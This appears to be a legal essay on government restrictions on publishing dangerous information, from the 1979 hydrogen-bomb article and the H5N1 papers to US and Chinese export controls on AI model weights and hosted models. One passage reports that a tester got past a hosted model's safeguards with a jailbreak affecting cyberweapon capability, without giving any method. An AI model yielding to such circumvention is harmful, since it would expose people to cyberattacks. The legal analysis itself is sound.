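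## The hydrogen bomb article and the bird flu papers

Encryption programs and gun files worried officials because a machine could run them. Governments have also tried to stop the publication of ordinary prose that they thought could help someone kill huge numbers of people. In 1979 the US government used a secrecy statute against a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. In 2012 the Dutch government used export law against research on bird flu, and the dispute directly tested the EU's exemptions for public information and basic research.

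### Secret from the moment of creation

Most American secrecy rules cover only information that the government owns or controls, but the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, is much broader. It defines "restricted data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. Data stays in this category until the government removes it, no matter who produced it or how. On the government's reading, a physicist who works out a bomb design alone has created restricted data, which is why lawyers call such data "born secret".

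Under the Atomic Energy Act, it is a crime to disclose restricted data with reason to believe that the disclosure will injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. The government can also ask a court to block a disclosure before it happens. The Act has no exemption for published information like the EAR's.

Officials could sometimes restrict publication without going to court. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked a science magazine to cut an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine complied and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed.

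*The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training, to write about the secrecy around nuclear weapons. Over six months he visited weapons plants with the Energy Department's permission, interviewed people who worked there, and pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance and had never had access to classified weapons documents. In February 1979 the magazine sent the department a copy of the article and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant part of the article was restricted data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

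### An article built from public facts

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) reluctantly granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, barring the magazine from publishing the technical parts while the case continued. He knew of no earlier American case in which a court had restrained a publication in this way, and he first offered to send the dispute to a panel of weapons scientists and media representatives. The editors would not compromise on their First Amendment rights, according to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press.

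The magazine argued that any diligent reader could find the same information. A physicist at a government laboratory swore that a competent colleague could derive it from an encyclopedia article. The government answered that public facts can become dangerous once someone selects and connects them. Bethe, now a government witness, swore that the public literature did not describe the central design ideas. Warren agreed that some of the concepts were not public. He added that even where the facts were public, Morland had needed skill to recognise the relevant ones and guess correctly. He cited G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

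The argument has some force, since a finished explanation can save its reader years of work. But it is hard to limit, because nearly all research and reporting combines known facts into something new. It would easily cover model weights, because a developer can train a model on public text with published methods and still produce a file that nobody had before.

### The Pentagon Papers standard

The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case, which the Supreme Court had decided for the newspapers by six votes to three in June 1971. The Court's short opinion held only that the government had not justified a prior restraint, and all nine justices wrote separately. Lawyers usually take the test from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, which Justice Byron White joined. Stewart would have allowed an injunction only if disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the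 nation or its people. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court had suggested that a government at war could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troop ships.

Warren saw three differences between the two cases:

- The Pentagon Papers were history, about events three to twenty years in the past.
- The government had given no convincing reason why publishing them affected national security, beyond possible embarrassment.
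- A specific statute, the Atomic Energy Act, prohibited disclosing the information in Morland's article.

He considered the statute the most important difference. It is probably also the soundest, because some of the justices in 1971 had stressed that Congress had not authorised an injunction. The second difference understates the government's earlier case. Stewart thought publishing some of the documents would harm the national interest, but he required more than that to stop a newspaper from publishing.

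Warren also held that the article met Stewart's test, so he could have issued the injunction even without the statute. This is doubtful, because the harm he described would be serious but is neither certain nor immediate. He accepted that a country needs a large industry and skilled scientists to build a hydrogen bomb, and he thought the article "could possibly" help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends and build one sooner.

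Judge Warren seems to have stopped the hydrogen bomb article because of what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped it, someone could later correct the mistake, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. Judge Davis reasoned similarly about gun files in 2016. When the possible harm is as large as nuclear war, this argument can justify a restraint even if the harm is very unlikely, and a government could make the same argument about a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

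### How the secret got out

The injunction lasted almost six months. In that time a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a 1956 report with detailed bomb design information on the library shelves at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. The government said someone had declassified it by mistake, and in June Warren ruled that such a mistake did not put the report in the public domain. Under the Commerce Department's definition, the report would probably have counted as published.

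The lawsuit also revealed information. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that the government's court filings had confirmed that Morland's design was largely right, which nobody could have learned from unclassified sources. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, then wrote another senator a letter describing what he had deduced. He included a diagram and sent copies to several newspapers. On 15 September the government obtained an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley that planned to print the letter. Early the next morning the Madison Press Connection, with a circulation of 11,398, published it in a special edition, as Time's *Printing atomic "secrets"* reported.

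The Justice Department dropped its suit the following day. Its spokesman said Hansen's letter had exposed the three critical concepts the government was trying to protect, according to The Daily Collegian's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979). He also said the disclosure had injured the United States, and he did not rule out criminal charges, but a year later the Department announced that it would not prosecute. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit disposed of the appeal on 1 October with a one-word entry, "dismissed", in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). Morland's article appeared that November.

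In *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, Parker (2009) considers Warren's opinion a continuing precedent for decisions about classified material. Judges can cite it, but it binds no other court, and no higher court reviewed its reasoning. The injunction bound only the people the government had sued, while others were working out the same facts independently. Only India and North Korea have since claimed a first hydrogen bomb test, and India did so 19 years later. A lack of industrial capacity was probably a much bigger obstacle than a lack of anything Morland could explain.

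### Two papers on bird flu

In a brief to Warren, the Federation of American Scientists had warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as genetic engineering. Such a conflict arose in 2011 over H5N1, a bird flu virus that kills about 60% of the people known to have caught it, nearly all of whom caught it from birds. That September, at a conference in Malta, the virologist Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced that his team had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human flu. As few as five mutations were enough. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had obtained a similar result. Fouchier submitted his work to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

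The US government had funded both teams, and its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Authorised researchers would get the full versions, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. The journals did not have to follow the board's advice. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the request unprecedented in scientific research. That may well be true of biology, but it overlooks Bethe's 1950 article.

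In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened a group of experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, who concluded that withholding details was unworkable and that full publication would help health agencies spot dangerous strains early. The EU's disease agency, the ECDC, also favoured open publication in *Laboratory-created A(H5N1) viruses transmissible between ferrets* (2012).

American export law created a further problem, because the withheld details would have lost the EAR's exclusion for fundamental research. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis*, a later article on horsepox research, argues that this would have kept the details from public-health partners abroad. Licences could have solved part of that problem, but publishing everything required no licence.

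At the end of March 2012 the board reversed its advice. It recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and, by 12 votes to 6, publishing Fouchier's after some further clarification. According to Charatsis in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, the revisions seem to have been mostly changes of wording and emphasis.

### A licence to submit a manuscript

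*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, but Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (Arms Control Law, 2015) reports that many Dutch officials had wanted to block publication but had no law for doing so. Slides from a 2015 meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention, posted online by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, describe an export licence as "the only instrument available". The EU regulation then in force, the predecessor of Regulation 2021/821, listed H5N1 and controlled related technology, so the government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscripts to *Science* in the United States.

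Fouchier at first intended to publish without an export licence, according to *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. On 23 April 2012, three Dutch ministries held an international expert meeting on the risks and benefits of publication. Fouchier applied for the licence under protest the next day. The government granted it on 27 April, as its 2012 letter to parliament confirms, and attached no conditions. *Science* published the work in June.

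Export law was hard to apply to a journal article. Charatsis asks who the exporter is when an author sends a manuscript to an editor in another country, who forwards it to reviewers in several more. The Dutch government chose the author, because an author can withdraw a paper until it appears, and accepted publication in a journal as the end use. Officials reviewing an ordinary export can check who will receive the item, but here a license to send the manuscript to one American journal would in practice let anyone in the world read the results.

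### How the Haarlem court read the exemptions

Erasmus Medical Center sued, and in September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. Both sides agreed that the EU regulation covered H5N1 and the related technology, so the dispute was about the exemptions. Charatsis, who worked from the published judgment, describes how the court interpreted each exemption.

The EU definition of basic scientific research excludes work aimed mainly at a practical goal, so Fouchier argued that his aim was to understand the genetics of airborne transmission. The Dutch foreign ministry replied that even if the overall purpose was fundamental, the individual experiments had practical aims. The court agreed that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal", according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013). The court also said that scientists cannot decide for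 themselves whether their work is basic, and it read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation's main purpose is to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

This reading exempts little laboratory science, because every experiment tries to make something happen, yet the definition expressly includes experimental work. But Fouchier had weakened his case by also promoting the research as a step towards better surveillance and vaccines. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who helped develop the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, told Arms Control Law that Fouchier's descriptions of his work were "not so coherent".

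On the public domain, Fouchier pointed out that the techniques for modifying flu viruses had been in print since 2000 and that scientists had identified the relevant kinds of mutation after earlier pandemics. The court answered that his team had nevertheless "taken steps and made choices that have led to entirely new outcomes", in the translation given by Palù (2013). The ministry had argued that leading journals would not have accepted the papers if they contained nothing new. Warren had reasoned similarly about Morland's article. The judgment also implies that a plan to publish is not enough to place work in the public domain, since these manuscripts were awaiting publication in a journal and still needed a licence.

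### Objections from scientists, and the reply

Giorgio Palù, president of the European Society for Virology, wrote to the president of the European Commission three weeks after the ruling. Palù warned that the list covered around 90 pathogens, that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 papers a year on them, and that an easy application in the Netherlands reportedly took about eight weeks. In an outbreak, other scientists may need the results much sooner. He feared that researchers in strict countries would fall behind those elsewhere. He also argued that terrorists with the right facilities could make a more powerful weapon, such as smallpox, from information that was already public.

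Export controls had covered technical information for decades, so Andrew Pekosz, an American virologist, was wrong when he told CIDRAP that export licences were meant for tangible things on a list. Fouchier made a better criticism, which was that the list omitted H7N9, a new flu strain that had infected 135 people in China that year and killed 43. He could therefore publish experiments on that virus without a licence.

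The court accepted that licensing would delay some papers and might restrict access to the most sensitive findings. It gave priority to non-proliferation, citing the regulation's aims and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, and dismissed the fear of uneven enforcement as hypothetical. Fouchier got his licence in three days and published everything, so a defender of the Dutch approach could argue that a licence requirement is not a ban. But governments had already been debating his research for months, and an ordinary application might take longer.

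Some scientists doubted that the research was worth defending. In December 2013 Simon Wain-Hobson of the Pasteur Institute wrote, on behalf of the Foundation for Vaccine Research, that the research did not help to develop vaccines or drugs. Scientific American's *A Call for Urgent Talks on Mutant Flu-Strain Research* noted that his letter deliberately did not address export controls.

### An annulment without an answer

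On 15 July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the Haarlem judgment because winning the case could not have improved Fouchier's position, a ground unrelated to either exemption. The government had granted the licence without conditions, and he had lost nothing except legal fees. The court would not rule just to settle the question for future cases. According to Charatsis, it concluded that the government should not have accepted Fouchier's administrative appeal and that the Haarlem court should not have heard the case.

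The only judgment in this dispute that interpreted the exemptions therefore has no legal effect. The Dutch government nevertheless believed that the litigation had vindicated its approach. Van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that, in the common opinion, scientists still needed a licence, and that anyone who objected should go to court before applying for one. Bernstein had challenged the American encryption rules in much the same way. A scientist who takes this route may have to wait years for a ruling before publishing the paper.

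Neither Dutch court seems to have addressed publication in a Dutch journal. The manuscript would stay in the EU until publication, but readers outside the EU could then open it online. The current EU regulation treats such access as an export, so an author would probably still need a licence.

European practice therefore differs from the Commerce Department's rule on first publication, the step that matters most for open weights. The Commerce Department lets authors submit a paper or post a file without asking permission first. The Dutch government demanded a licence for that step, and EASAC, which represents Europe's science academies, has also said that publishing some results of this kind falls within the EU regulation. If the EU added model weights to its control list, a European developer could not safely rely on the exemption for a first release, even if every training method was already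 published.

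## United States rules on AI models, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the first American export control on AI model weights, which did not cover published weights. Four months later it announced it would not enforce the control. In June 2026 it instead sent one company a letter that led to the worldwide shutdown of two hosted models. Neither the control nor the letter restricted open weights, but both help show how the government might try to restrict them.

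### Entry 4E091

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also added an entry to the Commerce Control List, 4E091, to control the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations.

The Bureau used training compute as a stand-in for capability and was willing to consider better measures later. For a simple network, its technical notes count six operations per weight for every item of training data: two to produce the output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. So a model with a trillion weights reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Fine-tuning counts towards the total. If more than a tenth of the training uses unpublished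 data that another model generated, the developer must add the operations that produced the data and, unless the other model's weights are public, the operations that trained that model. Without this rule, a company could stay under the threshold by training a small model on a large one's answers.

Exporting these weights to any country required a licence. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partners, such as Japan and Germany, could use a licence exception if they met security conditions and kept the weights out of China and other arms-embargoed countries. The Bureau would normally refuse licences to everyone else. The control also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to American export law. It placed no new restriction on using a model through an API.

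The letter E in 4E091 marks the weights as "technology", while software entries have a D. The Bureau did not explain this choice, and it described AI models elsewhere in the rule as software programs. It probably chose "technology" so that the deemed-export requirement would apply. That requirement leaves out object code, which a weights file resembles more than it does source code. If the Bureau had listed weights as software, an American laboratory could probably have shared them with its foreign staff without a licence. The rule supports this explanation, because it exempts permanent employees of companies based in the United States and partner countries from the requirement, which would be unnecessary if the requirement did not apply to weights.

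Classifying weights as technology also kept them from being treated like encryption software. In 1996, the Commerce Department refused to exempt published encryption software because of what the software does, and the 2025 rule reprints that explanation in its entry for encryption. The Bureau could have used the same reason to deny an exemption for published weights, which are at least as functional, but it let the ordinary exemption for published information apply.

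### Why the Bureau left open weights out

The first note to entry 4E091 exempts weights that count as published under § 734.7. The EAR do not cover published technology anyway, but the Bureau also gave policy reasons for the exemption. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less computing power and developers of closed models kept their best algorithms secret.

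The Bureau also saw benefits in open weights. Small research groups use them to study safety and to develop defences against cyberattacks. Small companies use them to build products, such as translation software, that need expertise the leading developers lack. Governments and independent researchers can examine the models for risks. The Bureau concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now", and that the government would keep watching.

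That judgement depended on the state of open models in January 2025. The UK government estimated that by July 2026 the gap it relied on was only a few months in cyber capabilities. The Bureau's reasons for controlling closed weights also seem to apply to open weights, which a terrorist group could obtain without stealing them. The Bureau warned that a terrorist group with a copy could have permanent access to everything the model can do, and that it would be difficult to stop leaked weights from spreading.

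A company with a model above the threshold would have needed a licence to send its weights to a Brazilian hospital, and the Bureau would probably have refused. Oddly, the company could have posted the same weights online, where the hospital could download them, without a licence. The Bureau may have thought companies were unlikely to do this, since it described the most advanced weights as valuable property that their developers guard closely. That is a reasonable guess about a company that sells access to its model, but less so about one that gives models away to sell something else.

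### The moving floor

The entry's second note also exempts any closed model trained with fewer operations than someone using the most efficient published methods would need to match the most capable published model on a set of common benchmarks. *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, points out that this threshold can rise as developers publish better models.

Suppose two American companies keep their models, Alder and Cedar, private. Training Alder took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and training Cedar took 4 × 10^26. In March, matching the best published model would take 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below 10^26, so the note makes no difference and both companies need a licence to export their weights. In June, a laboratory in Hangzhou publishes Osprey, a much better model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match. Alder took fewer, so its owner can export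 it without a licence, but Cedar's owner still needs one. In September, researchers publish a training method that halves the work, so matching Osprey would take only 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The floor stays at 3 × 10^26 because, under the note, better algorithms do not lower it; without that provision, Alder's owner would need a licence again.

The Bureau reasoned that nobody with harmful aims would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download. This extends the futility argument for the exemption to closed models. President Clinton took the opposite position in 1996, when he kept controls on encryption software even where comparable products were available abroad. Under the Bureau's reasoning, a Chinese laboratory could narrow the American control by publishing a better model.

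But the floor measures training operations, not the closed model's quality. A company with excellent secret algorithms might use 2.9 × 10^26 operations to train a model far better than Osprey, and could export it freely. If Cedar's developers had trained it badly and it scored below Osprey, they would still need a licence. In its explanation, the Bureau describes the exemption as covering models "less powerful" than the best open one, which is not quite what the note provides. An unsure exporter could rely on any official guidance that existed or ask the Bureau for a ruling.

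The rule for fine-tuned open models depends on the same floor. A company that trains a published model further and keeps the result private stays outside the entry unless the extra training exceeds both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the floor. With the floor at 3 × 10^26, a quarter is 7.5 × 10^25, so a bank could use up to that much computing to adapt Osprey and send the result to its office in São Paulo. The Bureau's explanation gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25, but the entry is the legal text. A developer that publishes its adapted version does not need this allowance, because publication also takes the new weights out of the EAR.

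### When a download counts as publication

WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, another law firm's guide, concludes that many open models would fall outside the entry, "depending on the terms of their license". No court seems to have decided which terms matter. The two things to check under § 734.7 are who can get the file and whether they may pass it on.

Many developers require users to fill in a form before downloading a model's weights. If the form asks only for a name and acceptance of the licence, and everyone who completes it gets the file, the weights are probably published. The regulation treats material as published if anyone can buy a subscription to it, and free registration is less restrictive than that. If employees review each application and reject some, the weights are not really available to the public. A site that blocks visitors from a few countries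 is harder to classify, but it is probably still publishing if those who get the file may pass it on, because the regulation requires availability to the public and does not specify every country.

Limits on use matter less because they do not stop anyone from sharing the file. A requirement to include the licence with each copy should not matter, since it only sets a condition on sharing.

A ban on sharing the weights is the main obstacle to claiming the exemption. The developer can argue that the ban only repeats copyright law, which the Bureau does not treat as a restriction. A novel, for example, counts as published even though buyers may not photocopy it. But whether copyright protects weights is unsettled, because a computer produced the numbers. If it does not, the ban rests on contract alone and looks more like a confidentiality agreement. A term forbidding users to pass the file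 to anyone in Iran or North Korea is risky for the same reason. A developer who adds such a term as a precaution under export law might weaken its claim to the exemption.

Entry 4E091 would have made release only to vetted researchers the least attractive choice for a model above the control threshold. The developer would have needed a licence, or a licence exception, for each transfer of the weights abroad. A developer that posted the same weights publicly would have needed neither. Restricted release also would not have raised the threshold for other developers. Vetting keeps some control over who has the model, so a government worried about misuse should probably encourage it.

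### An entry that stayed on the books

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration's Commerce Department issued a press release announcing the "rescission" of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, the head of the Bureau, Jeffery Kessler, had instructed enforcement officials not to enforce it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, describes the press release more exactly as announcing that the Department would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

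The Bureau needed a new rule to delete an entry from the Code of Federal Regulations, since a press release could not do so. In 2025 it listed among its plans a rule to rescind "portions" of the framework and put a more streamlined one in its place. In February 2026 it sent the White House a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", apparently the one it had planned. It withdrew the rule on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

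Two months later the GAO decided that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect". Rozenshtein's statement that the administration had rescinded the rule, and the same statement in the Harvard Law Review essay, are therefore not quite right. Entry 4E091 was still law in May 2026, although the Department had said it would not enforce it.

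This hardly affects open weights, which are exempt with or without the entry. It matters more to companies that send closed weights abroad, because a later administration could start enforcing the entry again. A company prosecuted for an export made in the meantime could use the press release as a good defence.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that, by the company's account, required it to suspend access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein describes the letter as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

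The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said that the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor software vulnerabilities. It said that the government already knew about these vulnerabilities and that other public models could find them too.

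Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, as most lawyers had expected, which the Department had often used to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* describes the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national.

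The two provisions cited in the letter give the order weak support. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, one was § 744.22 of the EAR, which concerns military-intelligence uses and users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter did not explain what military-intelligence use the models had, or why a rule about those countries should apply to a Canadian accountant. The other was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. This section is the better basis for a broad order, but it authorises controls only on exports.

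The government lifted the order in part before access returned on 1 July. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, had sued on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other grounds. Legion dropped the case once its access was restored, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirmed at the end of July in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The case, *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, therefore ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

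### Whether hosted access is an export

The letter described both sending the models out of the country and releasing them to foreign nationals as exports. The first is hard to apply to a hosted model because the weights stay on the company's servers, so the dispute is mostly about the meaning of "release".

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that a release must reveal the technology. The Bureau explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely being able to access technology is not one either. The Bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. A person who types a question into Fable receives an answer and never sees the weights, design or source code.

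The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model can do, the government could argue that giving access amounts to releasing the model. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards, slowly and imperfectly, from a compiled program to something like its source code. The comparison is good but not decisive, since distillation may be much easier to do on a large scale. In any case, a control aimed at distillation would target people who send millions of questions, which most foreign users don't do.

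Rozenshtein also considers the theory that the export is the model's answer. An answer explaining how to build a controlled cyberweapon might count as technology. This would avoid the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But the order restricted two whole models and did not mention any particular kind of answer. To justify a ban on everyone, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

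The Bureau's earlier position also counts against the order. In the AI Diffusion Rule, it presented apps and APIs as the way people around the world could keep using advanced American models while the weights remained controlled. It also exempted the permanent foreign employees of American companies, whom the June order covered. An agency can change its position, but a court would expect some explanation, and the letter gave very little.

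The exemption in § 734.7 does not help with hosted weights, but it is a little more promising if the government treats the model's answers as the export. Anyone could subscribe to Fable, and a subscription open to everyone is a form of publication. But the model writes each answer for one user on request, so the answer was not available to the public beforehand. Only answers that repeat published information would clearly be exempt. These might still be a large share of the answers, and if Anthropic was right about the vulnerabilities, they could include some of those that worried the government.

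Under the current text of the EAR, ordinary use of a hosted model is probably not an export. The House of Representatives seems to have read the EAR the same way. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access and would be largely unnecessary if the EAR already covered it.

### Whether a letter could stop an open release

Suppose an American laboratory announces that it will publish a model's weights, and the government sends it a similar letter before the release. The government's case would be stronger in one respect than it was in June, because posting a file for foreigners to download is much closer to sending it abroad than answering their questions is. The letter could also stop the laboratory from emailing the weights to a partner in London, unless a court accepted that the weights were already exempt as research results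 awaiting publication.

Stopping the publication itself would be harder. The "is informed" provisions impose licence requirements on items that are subject to the EAR. Published weights are not subject to the EAR, even if the developer never asked permission to publish them, and a letter to one company cannot amend the regulations. The laboratory could therefore post the weights on Friday and argue that it had never needed a licence.

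The government might fall back on the stricter reading of § 734.7, under which the weights are still controlled at the moment of upload. But that reading contradicts the Bureau's 2016 explanation, and a court should be reluctant to convict anyone who relied on that explanation. The laboratory would have a weaker defense than an ordinary author, though, because it would have learned from the letter that the government no longer agreed. The government could also rely directly on its statutory power to impose interim controls, since the exemption is only a regulation. No court has ruled on whether that power can override the exemption for one company.

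Companies would probably comply with the letter for a time even if it was unlawful, because few executives would risk prison over a disputed reading of a regulation. Anthropic complied within hours with an order that relied on a more strained reading of "export" than this letter would.

The government would need the letter only for a short time, because the Commerce Department could quickly add a paragraph on weights to § 734.7, as it did for gun files. The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, took effect without prior public comment. Just Security notes that "is informed" letters often come before broader public restrictions. After such a change to § 734.7, the laboratory would have to rely mainly on the First Amendment.

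The government's June letter ordered Fable and Mythos offline after people had begun using them, which worked because Anthropic ran the servers. A letter sent after a laboratory had released a model's weights openly would achieve almost nothing, so officials would need to know about the release, and roughly what the model could do, beforehand. A hurried letter also invites suspicion of favouritism. Some observers wondered whether the government had singled out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Days before the order, Amodei had proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous models on the basis of outside testing, with protections against political favouritism, but the letter included neither.

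### Federal policy on open weights

The Remote Access Security Act would do little to change the status of published weights, which are outside export control, but it could affect people who use them. A company in a restricted country can download a large open model but may have to rent advanced chips to run it. If those chips are export-controlled, the company's American cloud provider might need a licence to rent them out.

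The federal government has continued to treat open weights leniently. Its August 2026 review of AI models reportedly exempted American open-weight models. If so, the Trump administration adopted much the same position as the Biden administration's January 2025 rule, even though it had declined to enforce that rule and had since shut down two closed models. The exemption would also let an American developer publish a model that the government might restrict if the developer hosted it. A review of American models could not address Chinese models in any case.

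## China's draft controls on frontier model weights

Most of the capable open models come from China, so Chinese law on first releases may affect the supply of open weights more than anything in the EAR. On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government proposed adding the most advanced AI models to its export control list. Publishing such a model's weights for the first time would apparently require a licence, though officials would grant it more or less automatically.

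### A draft list and a duty already in force

The list is the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which China has revised several times since 2001. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones, as Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) explains. A July 2025 revision added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, an English translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, takes the additions as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in these technologies.

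In Announcement No. 48, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. They invited comments until 15 November. The new prohibitions and licence requirements have no legal force until the ministries issue the final catalogue, and the announcement gives no date for its release.

The same announcement created a second duty that took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue is in force, anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies must first register the export on the Commerce Ministry's website. This includes exports that a company had started but not finished by 16 October. Exporters must register when:

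- they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, for example by selling a patent
- they license a Chinese technology for use abroad
- a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of a Chinese technology
- the ministry tells them to, by a notice or similar means

The list does not mention open releases. They probably count as licensing, because a developer who publishes weights under an open licence permits people abroad to use them. But the registration form suits ordinary sales better, because exporters must identify the recipient, the destination and the expected value of the export. A developer offering a free download does not know who will download it or where they live. American munitions licences were similarly unsuited to free encryption programs in the 1990s.

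Some developers have registered anyway. In *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* (2026), Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported a week after the announcement that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered smoothly and completed open releases and overseas licensing. The article was meant to calm fears of a ban, so the account had good reason to pick easy cases. Still, the report suggests that officials expect developers to register open releases and do not delay them for long.

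Registration differs from a licence because the announcement does not require official approval or set a waiting period. Yuyuan Tantian says the purpose is to learn in advance what companies want to export. The nearest American equivalent is the notice that people publishing encryption code had to send from 2000, but they could send it when they posted the code.

### The three tests

The draft restricts the core technology of a large model if the model meets any one of three tests, according to Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, an article in the Chinese magazine Southern Window:

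- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, which here means weights
- its capability is at a leading global level, defined as the top ten

Yuyuan Tantian reports the same three figures, except that it has "more than" in place of "at least" for the first two.

The ranking test is the hardest to apply. Neither account identifies who ranks the models or on which benchmarks, and different rankings often disagree. Rong puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the top ten without naming a ranking. Public rankings also mostly cover models that people can already use, so a developer preparing a first release may have to estimate the model's rank from its own tests. The rank may also change while the developer waits, since a model in eighth place in March can easily be twelfth by May.

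The top-ten test is a little like the threshold in the American entry 4E091, which rises when someone publishes a better open model. But any better model, open or closed, could push a Chinese model out of the top ten. A model that drops out would still need a licence if it met the compute or size test, because those thresholds are fixed until the ministries change them. The ministries have promised to remove technologies that are no longer advanced, according to the spokesperson's answers in Wallstreetcn's *Two Ministries Plan to Prohibit or Restrict Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026).

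Training data can also make a model subject to export controls, whatever its size. The draft prohibits exporting models trained on China's "core data" and restricts those trained on its "important data". Both terms come from Chinese data security law, and core data is the more sensitive category. A small model trained on detailed geological surveys might need a licence when a much larger chatbot does not.

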